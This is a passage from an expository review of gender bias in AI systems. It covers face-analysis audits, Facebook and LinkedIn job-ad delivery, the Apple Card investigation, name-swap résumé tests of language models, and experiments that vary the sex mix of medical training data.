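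The portraits were an easy test because people faced the camera in decent light. But the European pictures tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have produced some of the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose pictures were consistent and whose parliament has both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The programs still got between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women wrong, against at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men, so picture quality can't explain the whole gap.

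None of the companies said what training data it had used. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the data contained too few people like the ones the programs misjudged. They added that skin colour itself might not be the cause, since it may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that the training data also lacked. They also discussed the decision threshold, which the companies had set and customers could not change.

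The error rates help somewhat to distinguish these causes. A threshold that favours "man" misclassifies women as men more often than the reverse, and Face++'s results for darker-skinned people have that pattern. IBM's program made far more mistakes on darker-skinned people of both genders than on lighter-skinned people, and moving one threshold can't cause that. The program must have been worse at telling women from men when their skin was darker. A lack of suitable training examples would cause this, but other faults could too.

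Microsoft and IBM both responded with new versions. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, collected more pictures with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. IBM also described using broader data and a better model. Changing both at once was sensible engineering, but we can't tell from the improvement how much of the original problem came from the data.

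Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had left out, and found error rates for the same group of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its system, and that guessing gender is a different task from recognising individuals.

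The contrast between the two sets of companies suggests that public criticism led to the repairs. It is less clear how well the repairs work on other kinds of photos. The three original companies knew which kind of test they had failed, and a low error rate on parliamentary portraits doesn't guarantee a low one on blurry snapshots.

Gender gaps also appear in face recognition, though Amazon was right that this is a different task from guessing gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 recognition algorithms for a report in December 2019. It found that false matches, in which a program mistakes two people for the same person, were generally more common among women than men, though the gap was smaller than the gaps by race. The institute did not establish the causes, but it noticed that several algorithms from Chinese developers avoided the high false-match rates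 for East Asian faces that were common in other algorithms, which hints at an effect of training data. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its feature for guessing gender from a photograph.

### Job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn

In job advertising, gender bias may come from what the platform optimizes for as well as from its data. An employer supplies the ad, a budget and a description of the people who may see it. Each time the platform has a free slot on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the eligible ads. The winner depends on the bids and on relevance, which is largely a prediction of whether this person will engage with the ad. If women have clicked on fewer ads for mechanics, a model that predicts clicks may send such ads mostly to men, even when the employer asked to reach everyone.

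Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether ad delivery skews by gender. They first varied only the budget. The same ad for the same audience reached over 55% men when the budget was very low and under 45% when it was high. They attribute this to other advertisers paying more to reach women, which makes a low-budget ad lose more of those auctions. This kind of gap can arise without a biased model.

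They then kept the budget fixed and varied the content. Two ads had the same target audience, but the people who saw the one for bodybuilding were on average more than 75% men, and those who saw the one for cosmetics were on average more than 90% women. The picture caused most of the difference. When the ads had no picture, headline or text, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding ad's viewers and 40% of the cosmetics ad's, presumably because the ads linked to different websites. Adding words changed these shares little.

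Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and predicting who would like them, rather than adapting to more clicks from men on the bodybuilding ad. Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours. The gender proportions reversed within an hour, while the rates at which women and men clicked did not change significantly. In the other, they made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the image. When the ads targeted all US users, the people shown the invisible "masculine" and "feminine" pictures were about 60% and 45% men, respectively, much as with the visible versions. Viewers' reactions to the images can't explain this difference, because the images were invisible to them.

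Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different pictures for each. Men made up over 90% of the people who saw the ads for lumber jobs. Women made up about 85% of those who saw the ads for supermarket cashiers in the most extreme case, and over 65% of those who saw the ads for janitors. All the ads ran at the same time with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers.

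Facebook could still argue that more men than women are qualified to cut down trees. This objection matters in the United States because the law lets employers prefer qualified people. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an experiment to address it. They ran pairs of ads for jobs that require similar qualifications, but in each pair one employer or industry had many more women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but 98% of drivers at Domino's were men and more than half of those at Instacart were women. If a platform considers only qualifications, the two ads should reach the same mix of men and women.

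For software engineers, the researchers paired Nvidia, where women made up as little as 14% of technical staff according to third-party data, with Netflix, where the figure was 35%. For sales staff, they paired a car dealer with a jeweller, because women held 17.9% of sales jobs in car dealerships and 62% in jewellery shops. They ran each pair three times, on different audiences.

LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers the gender of the people who saw an ad, but it does report their county. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience with only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, so they could infer a viewer's gender from the county. LinkedIn hides counties with two or fewer recipients, so this method missed between 31% and 44% of recipients in the trials for which the paper gives a breakdown.

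| Trials with a statistically significant gender gap | Facebook, seeking applicants | Facebook, seeking views | LinkedIn, seeking applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the gender gaps in who saw the ads ran in the same direction as those in the existing workforce, so more women saw the Instacart, Netflix and jewellery ads. Differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain this. On LinkedIn, one of nine trials barely reached statistical significance, and the paper describes the direction of that result inconsistently.

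The tests on LinkedIn failed to find a gap, but that does not prove that none exists. In one delivery-driver trial, women made up 54% of the identifiable recipients of the Instacart ad and 49% of those of the Domino's ad, a difference in the direction one would expect from a biased system. With only 900 identifiable recipients across both ads, however, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. Imana and colleagues can say with confidence that any gap on LinkedIn was much smaller than Facebook's. For the sales jobs, the test statistic was 11 or more on Facebook and between 1.5 and 2.2 on LinkedIn, with 1.96 as the threshold for significance.

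The columns for Facebook compare two settings that an advertiser can choose. An ad can seek people likely to take an action such as applying, or it can seek as many viewers as possible. The gap between the paired ads shrank for all three jobs when the researchers asked only for views, so the objective contributed to it. It didn't disappear, which puts the rest of the responsibility on choices that Facebook made. (The researchers ran the two versions one after the other, so some of the change could come from timing.)

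Both the data and the settings contribute to this problem. Facebook's records of who clicks on what may be accurate, but they become a problem when the company uses predicted clicks to decide who sees a job ad. The harm would be smaller if the system had a different objective or if women and men clicked alike. Without access to the system, outsiders cannot work out how much the data and the objective each contribute.

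The campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral words and pictures, and paid Facebook to show them in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. KVIA, an American television station, reports that mostly men saw the ads for mechanics and mostly women saw those for preschool teachers. These tests did not control for qualifications the way Imana and colleagues had. Global Witness quotes Facebook as saying in its defence that the system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in".

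The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner, on 18 February 2025. According to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025), the Institute said that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. The Institute accepted the tests as grounds to presume discrimination, which Meta then failed to disprove. A complainant therefore didn't have to prove what inside the system caused the gap.

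A lawyer for Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights group that brought the case, discussed it in October 2026 in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. She said Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. If so, the algorithm does not have to rely on proxies for gender, and the choice of inputs is another setting that may contribute to the bias. She also said the Institute found no discrimination by age, although the tests had shown uneven delivery across age groups too. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

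France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It called the system indirect discrimination based on sex, which roughly means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage without good reason. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the watchdog recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to describe them. Meta responded, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." The groups behind the complaint said this appeared to be the first such decision by a European regulator, though the Dutch one had come eight months earlier.

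### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and, he said, her credit score was higher than his. Steve Wozniak, one of Apple's founders, reported a tenfold difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not take gender into account. That doesn't rule out bias, as the example of the deleted gender column showed. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation.

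Unlike most outside researchers, the department could demand internal records, question the bank's staff and analyse the underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, published in March 2021, found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or caused by rules that seemed neutral. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally received similar results.

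The complaints arose because the bank assessed each applicant separately, and married people who share their money don't necessarily share a credit record. One spouse may hold the accounts while the other is only an authorised user. The department criticised the bank for explaining its decisions badly, which had added to the suspicion.

This was a strong investigation, but it compared people with similar incomes, debts and credit histories, so it doesn't show that the card treated women and men equally overall. The comparison leaves out any gap that arises because women's incomes or histories differ from men's. Lenders may generally use that information because it helps predict repayment. Someone can object to that standard without disputing the finding.

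### How typical the cases are, and what a dataset audit could have caught

These four systems are not a random sample, because researchers test products that they already suspect and can access. Rejected job applicants may never learn that software assessed them. Even where access is possible, testing is slow and expensive. The comparison of Facebook and LinkedIn took months of preparation and nearly $5,000 of advertising. When Dastin wrote about Amazon, the American Civil Liberties Union was challenging a law that allowed prosecutors to charge people for testing hiring websites for discrimination. A few cases selected this way can show that serious gaps have occurred, but not what share of AI systems have them.

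A data audit looks most promising in the Amazon case. Before training, the team could have estimated the number of women in the data, checked whether "women's" and the names of women's colleges were associated with worse labels, and ranked all 50,000 terms by how strongly they indicated gender. "Executed" and "captured" might have appeared on that list, but so would many harmless words, and the list wouldn't have shown which of them the models were going to use. If the fault lay in a target that rewarded resemblance to past applicants, the auditors would have had to examine the target as well.

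An audit of face-analysis data would have had to count people by gender and skin type together. Adience passes an audit that counts only women and men, but fails one that also counts skin type. If the companies' own training data had the same gap, a combined count would have exposed it with little effort. The count would not have predicted the error rates of 34.7% at IBM and 20.8% at Microsoft, and customers couldn't have done it because the companies didn't disclose the data.

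An auditor with Facebook's click records could have seen that women and men respond to different job ads, and warned against using those records to decide who sees them. No such audit would have shown the effect of the ad's budget, because that effect depends on what rival advertisers bid while the ad is running, and those bids aren't in the training data.

The Apple Card case illustrates the opposite risk, that a dataset audit could raise a false alarm. The regulator compared similar applicants and found no discrimination. If an auditor had earlier found lower incomes or shorter credit histories among the women in the bank's data, that would have looked like a warning of discrimination. The auditor might also have struggled to compare women with men, since US rules generally stop lenders from asking credit-card applicants their sex.

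## Experiments that change only the gender in a prompt or résumé

Researchers can test a language model for gender bias by giving it the same résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Nothing else differs, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. The regulator that examined the Apple Card had to look instead for women and men who happened to have similar finances. Economists developed the résumé method to study human employers, sending them fictitious applications and counting the replies.

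Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 13 language models, using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model had to say yes or no to a phone interview for every candidate in 48,048 pairs, and the two candidates in a pair differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both the same answer about 95% of the time. In 1,750 pairs it accepted only the man, and in 827 only the woman, so

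gap = (1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 1.92 percentage points in favour of men

If the model had ignored gender, the pairs with different answers would have split about evenly. A split this uneven is practically impossible by chance.

Some researchers assign names and qualifications at random across many résumés instead of matching pairs. Any one woman may then be better or worse qualified than any one man, but the differences average out in a large sample.

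Both designs measure only the response to the gender signal. Like the regulator's comparison of similar applicants, they miss gaps caused by real differences between women's and men's résumés, such as career breaks.

### Studies that point in opposite directions

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, describe 2024 tests of three models that work like a search engine. These models convert each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. Wilson and Caliskan put 80 different names on each of 554 résumés and selected the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. They then checked whether men's or women's names appeared in that group more often than chance would explain. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of nine occupations and three models.

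Most later studies used chat models. An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five chat models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications (summarised in their 2025 VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*). Rozado (2026, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations and asked which candidate suited the job better. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025, *Who Gets the Callback?*) used 332,044 real job advertisements from India and no résumés, asking six smaller open models to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X".

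In the newest study, *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026), six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and then scored them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), Bocconi University's account of the paper puts the average gap in scores near zero.

| Study | The models' task | Average result |
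|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Men's names ahead in 14 of 27 tests, women's in 3, no clear difference in 10 |
| An and colleagues | Score one résumé from 0 to 100 | All five models favour women, GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.45 points |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | All 22 models favour women, who win 56.9% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to one candidate | From 1.9 percentage points in favour of men to 5.8 in favour of women |
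| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" | Women win between 1.4% and 87.3% of the time, depending on the model |
| PNAS study | Score résumés that models wrote | Near zero |

The percentages Wilson and Caliskan report, 51.9% for men and 11.1% for women, are shares of the 27 tests, not of candidates. They don't measure how large each gap was.

### Occupation

The PNAS study's average of zero hides gaps in both directions. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs. Where women hold over 80% of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same margin. When the researchers simulated a first round of screening for the most male-dominated occupations, women passed 4.8 percentage points less often than men.

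Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argued in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancelling out explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. On that view, a study will find that models favour men if it includes many male-dominated jobs, and women if it includes many female-dominated ones.

Opposite biases in different occupations can't be the whole explanation for an average of zero, because two studies found that models favoured women across occupations. The models Rozado tested preferred women in all 70 occupations, although the result for carpenters was not statistically significant. An and colleagues also found that models favoured women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

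Apart from any overall tilt towards one gender, models' preferences change with the job in a way that is fairly consistent across studies. Rozado found a correlation of 0.48 between women's share of an occupation and how often the models chose women for it. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in over 14,000 artificial CVs modelled on the Mexican labour market. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when the researchers relabelled them as men's, and men's CVs for nursing jobs scored higher when relabelled as women's. The search models are an exception, because the gender gaps Wilson and Caliskan found did not reliably follow the make-up of the workforce.

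Models differ widely in how often they choose a woman over a man. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's tests, Ministral almost never chose the woman, while Gemma usually did. The researchers then adjusted each model's decision threshold until it chose women for exactly half of the jobs, but the models still chose women and men for different occupations. Depending on the model, between 21% and 38% of the women would have had to change occupation to match the men's distribution. Most models also chose women for the lower-paid jobs.

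An employer who checks only the average could approve a model that disadvantages women in engineering and men in nursing, so Carrasco Farré wants auditors to test each occupation separately. That requires much larger samples, because a gap of 2.7% is hard to distinguish from noise when an occupation has only a few dozen test résumés.

### Scoring, choosing and the order of the list

Rozado's study most directly tests whether the task affects gender bias, because the same models judged the same CVs in two ways. They picked the woman 56.9% of the time when they had to choose between a man and a woman. When they rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average rating was a negligible 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference.

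Making a model choose between CVs reveals preferences that don't show up in scores. Two CVs that both deserve an 8 get the same score, but a model that has to pick one can be swayed by something trivial, such as which CV comes first. The models Rozado tested picked the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models had a significant preference for the first candidate.

The order of the CVs doesn't explain the preference for women. Rozado showed every pair twice with the names swapped, so a model that always picked the first CV would have chosen women exactly half the time. But an employer who submits each pair only once gets both effects together, and order had a larger effect than gender. Rozado's two averages imply that a woman was chosen about 70% of the time when she came first and 43% when she came second, compared with about 57% and 30% for a man.

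Small differences in scores also affect who advances once an employer sets a cutoff. In the experiment by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 35% of applicants a score of at least 80. With a cutoff of 80, white women were 1.4 percentage points more likely to advance than equally qualified white men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely.

The task thus helps explain why the gaps differ in size. It may also affect which gender the model favours, but the evidence for that is weak. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for a score, and men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. The two teams also used different jobs, résumés and names, and possibly different releases of the model, any of which could explain the opposite results.

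A test can also find no gap because it isn't sensitive enough. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, attributes some of the confusion in this field to researchers who try a single condition and rarely confirm that their test can detect bias. Researchers could easily check this by instructing a model to prefer men and seeing whether the test detects the preference.

### Names, labels and race

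The effect of a woman's name depends on the race it suggests. Based on the scores that An and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 Turbo, women scored 0.22 points higher than men among candidates with typically white names and 0.68 points higher among those with typically Black names. The second gap is larger mainly because Black men scored lowest of all.

Wilson and Caliskan's search models favored men's names overall, but in comparisons between Black men's and Black women's names, they favored the women's in 18 of the 27 tests and the men's in only 4 (counts inferred from the percentages). The average gender gap in such a study therefore depends partly on the racial mix of its names.

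Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used "Mr." and "Ms." instead of names because names can also suggest social class. But a model given only these titles and a job advertisement, with nothing about what either candidate has done, has little to go on except stereotypes. This may partly explain the extreme results of 1.4% and 87.3%.

In Rozado's experiment, the models chose women slightly more often when the CVs had a gender field as well as a name, with their share rising from 56.9% to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and divided the labels evenly between the genders, the preference disappeared. This confirms that the models had been responding to the gender cues and not to some difference between the CVs.

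The PNAS study shows that the way gender is signalled can also affect pay recommendations. When the researchers stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially wide pay gap, the difference could reach about $186. When the researchers used names instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, according to Antipov, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more. A model can also favour women on one measure and men on another, so a finding about who gets the interview doesn't show who would get the better offer.

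### Type of model and over-correction

The search models only measure how closely a résumé resembles a job description, whereas the chat models judge the candidate. Chat models also go through post-training, later training that shapes their behaviour, in which developers commonly try to discourage prejudiced answers. If developers overdo this, chat models could favour women while search models keep the biases of the text they learned from.

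Several researchers suspect that developers have overcorrected for gender bias. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that language models scoring résumés were biased against men, and called this "overdebiasing". An and colleagues list over-compensation by developers as one of two likely causes, along with a slant in the training text. Valerio Capraro of the University of Milan-Bicocca tested several GPT models for a similar effect. His team thought that training on human feedback might make models focus heavily on including women in traditionally male spaces, according to PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*.

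Gao and colleagues provide some support by comparing generations of models. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 12 later models, ten favoured women and two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no gap. One of the ten results is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Models that favoured women also tended to favour candidates with Black names, as one would expect if a general effort against discrimination had shifted both.

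The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) reports that most models in its experiments chose women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, but chose women and men about equally for layoffs and evictions. If the models simply rated women as more capable, they should have laid off more men than women. The pattern looks more like a tendency to avoid leaving women out of good outcomes, although other explanations are possible.

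The evidence for over-correction is still weak. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from before the supposed change, and An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women. Ministral's developers had also post-trained it to follow instructions, yet it chose the woman for only 1.4% of jobs. The recent models in the PNAS study showed almost no preference on average.

Both causes could operate together. Pre-training on human text could supply the stereotypes about occupations, and post-training could raise women's chances across the board. That would produce Rozado's pattern, in which women were ahead almost everywhere but tended to do best in jobs that women already dominate. The PNAS researchers saw something similar when they told the models to favour women, whose scores then rose too far whatever the occupation. Carrasco Farré puts the over-correction at more than 20%. An instruction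 to be neutral changed almost nothing. These results are only an analogy, because prompting a model is different from training it.

### Résumés and stories that models write

Most of these experiments had models judge prepared documents, but a model can also disadvantage women earlier, when it writes the document itself. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan gave ChatGPT typical men's and women's names and had it write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men. The study was published in *Nature* in 2025. Dylan Walsh, who wrote about it for the University of California, gives the average age difference as 1.6 years.

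The researchers then asked ChatGPT to rate the résumés, and it gave the highest ratings to older men. This is consistent with the finding that chat models favour women when résumés are identical, because here ChatGPT had invented shorter careers for the women and could then mark them down for it. The ratings alone don't show how much of the gap came from the invented careers and how much from the names.

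The PNAS researchers separated the two steps and found that the models scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed. The wording the models had chosen for women and men also affected the scores. The women's résumés emphasized friendliness and helping colleagues more, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a classifier could still identify the subject's gender from the remaining words with 81% accuracy. Deleting the gender from such a résumé would therefore leave proxies for it in the AI's own wording.

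Giving the models detailed information about education and experience reduced the differences in wording, presumably because the models had less to make up, but the bias in scoring remained.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) left the main character's gender open instead of swapping it. They had six models continue a story in which an animal says that it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. Across 23,800 stories about seven kinds of animal, 40.6% of the main characters had masculine pronouns and 2.2% had feminine ones. The rest were called "it", had no pronoun or, in two stories, were called "they".

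| | Neutral or ungendered | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

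The last column is calculated from the two before it. The bottom row comes from 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*, who completed a nearly identical story. They are not a representative sample, and all their stories took place at a river. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of characters were masculine and 2.8% were feminine. With the same setting, the models therefore created somewhat fewer masculine characters than these readers did, and about a fifth as many feminine ones.

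Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality can erase women. In a University of Washington article about the study, Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and that this has nearly eliminated female animals. The figures for cats fit her hypothesis. People made cats feminine more often than any other animal, but in the river stories the models left 88.6% of cats without a gender, while people left 52.7%.

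The comparison between models gives less support to the idea that neutral characters replace feminine ones in particular. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model but had the second-highest share of feminine characters, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. Across these six models, neutral characters seem mostly to replace masculine ones. The evidence is stronger that neutral language didn't correct the imbalance among gendered characters, 95% of whom were masculine.

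### Why the cause remains open

Random assignment shows that the gender signal changed the output. But like any output audit, these experiments can't determine whether the training data or the training method is responsible, because every CV goes to the same finished model.

Comparing several models doesn't show whether bias comes from the data or the settings, because developers change both together, as Microsoft and IBM did with face analysis. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals masculine, while the older GPT-4o made only 40.2% masculine, although both come from OpenAI. Finkley and colleagues think post-training probably contributed to such differences, but they can't rule out the pre-training data or the design of the models. Rozado also leaves the question open.

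Guilbeault and colleagues found that women appeared younger than men in more than 1.4 million online images and videos, particularly in well-paid occupations. The same was true of image collections used to train AI. Training data is therefore a plausible reason why ChatGPT made women younger in the résumés it wrote. But the researchers couldn't inspect ChatGPT's training data, and Guilbeault thinks the explanation is probably complex.

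Post-training is also hard to classify as either data or settings, because it uses data of its own, such as people's ratings of a model's answers. If raters preferred answers that favoured women, an auditor who examined only the pre-training web text would miss this cause of the model's bias.

The experiments vary some of the settings that apply when someone uses the model. Rozado's models showed a negligible preference for women when they scored CVs separately but a clear one when they chose between two, even though their weights stayed the same. This difference depends on how an employer asks the model to assess CVs, so a dataset audit could not have predicted it.

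## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test whether training data causes a gap between a model's results for women and men by training the same model several times, changing only the data, and comparing the results. Unlike an output audit, this separates the effect of the data from that of the settings. Retraining requires access to the data and enough computing power for repeated runs, so many of these experiments use medical models small enough for a university to train.

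Two training runs on nearly identical data give slightly different models by chance, so researchers comparing versions of a dataset train many models on each. Ideally, they also keep the total amount of data constant. Otherwise, an improvement after adding women's records might come from having more records overall.

### Chest X-rays

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). It used the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Larrazabal and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network on sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients. Every set had the same number of images, and the women's and men's images included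 the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the data and tested every model on women and men separately.

Each model's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Models trained only on men scored lower on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one group made up 25% of the training data, models still scored significantly lower on that group, averaged over all diseases, than with a 50/50 mix. Raising the group's share from 50% to 100% brought no further significant gain.

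The benefit of adding a group's images therefore levels off, as one would expect if the problem is a shortage of examples. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and with CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues reanalysed both collections and found that the mix of patients explains only part of the gap. Some patients in the NIH collection had a single image and others had up to 184, so a few people could dominate the training. The disease labels came from software that read radiologists' reports and could record "no finding" when a report only said that nothing had changed. Weng and colleagues therefore kept one image per patient, preferably one with a disease label, and trained models on sets that were 0%, 50% and 100% women.

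For most of the diseases, not every model did better on the sex that dominated its training data, so the mix of men and women was not the only cause of the gaps. In the NIH images, models detected pneumothorax better in men even after training only on women. In CheXpert, models detected the same disease better in women.

Anatomy can't easily explain this reversal because it doesn't change between collections. Researchers had suggested that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed in women's X-rays. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also tested each collection's pneumothorax models on the other collection's images. A large gap appeared only with NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on. Part of the gap may therefore come from the test images or their labels rather than the training.

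The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Larrazabal and colleagues mainly tested whether women's scores improve when the training data includes more women, and found that they do. Weng and colleagues compared women's scores with men's and found that the two often still differ after this change.

### Skin lesions

Experiments on skin cancer have given less consistent results. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, using seven sex ratios, from all men to all women. Each training and validation set had about 4,400 images, half of them malignant, with equal numbers of patients above and below age 60. They tested the models on a balanced set and repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data.

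Their standard model did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the patients. It did about equally well on both sexes with an equal mix, and still did when women made up 75% or 95%. It did better on women only when it had trained on women alone. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the models rely too much on visual cues typical of men, possibly hair and skin texture. They didn't test for statistical significance, and the pattern was weaker on images from two other collections.

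Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, found no significant effect of the share of women in the training data. They used 1,179 lesions from one of those other collections, which consists of smartphone photographs from Brazil, and varied the share of women from 0% to 100%. For each combination of model type, sex and performance measure, they fitted a line to see whether scores rose or fell as the share of women increased. None of the eight slopes was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

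But their neural network was still significantly more accurate for men (68.7%) than for women (65.0%). A much simpler model, which used ten hand-designed measurements such as asymmetry and colour, was about 68% accurate for both. Here the gap seems to depend more on the type of model than on the number of women in the data.

The null result is weak evidence against an effect of the mix. The dataset was small, and the network's accuracy on women did rise as their share increased. The p-value for that slope was 0.04, which would have been significant if it had been the only test. The researchers also found errors in the published data, including 45 cases in which two patients shared the same lesion number.

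The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. Raumanns and colleagues discuss a study in which Sies and colleagues tested a commercial skin-cancer network trained on over 150,000 images, mostly of men. The network showed no significant gap between the sexes. Even a small share of a dataset that large can include thousands of images of women, whereas 5% in the experiment by Raumanns and colleagues was only about 220 images. If the number of images of women matters more than their share, as the theory of small samples suggests, an audit that reports only percentages could wrongly flag the larger dataset as a problem.

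### Balancing with synthetic patients

Collecting more women's records takes time, so some developers add synthetic ones instead. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, tried this on a widely used Indian dataset of blood tests from 441 men and 142 women. They rebuilt four types of model that other researchers had used to predict liver disease, and trained each 100 times.

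All four models missed liver disease more often in women than in men. Medical Xpress' *Gender bias revealed in AI tools screening for liver disease* (2022) reported that the models missed 44% of cases in women and 23% in men. The paper's main text gives only the differences between women and men, which ranged from 2.6 to 24.1 percentage points. The news figures match one of the four, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The models also gave more false alarms for men, so they diagnosed men more readily whether or not the men were ill.

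Straw and Wu then balanced the data with SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones. For example, it might create a woman with an albumin reading of 3.2 from two women with readings of 3.0 and 3.4. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) did the same with two datasets, one on deaths among 299 heart-failure patients and the other on coronary artery disease.

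The gap in this table is the share of women's cases that a model missed minus the share of men's cases it missed. A negative gap means that the model missed a larger share of men's cases.

| Model | Gap before balancing (points) | Gap after | Overall accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease, random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 | 78.2% | 81.7% |
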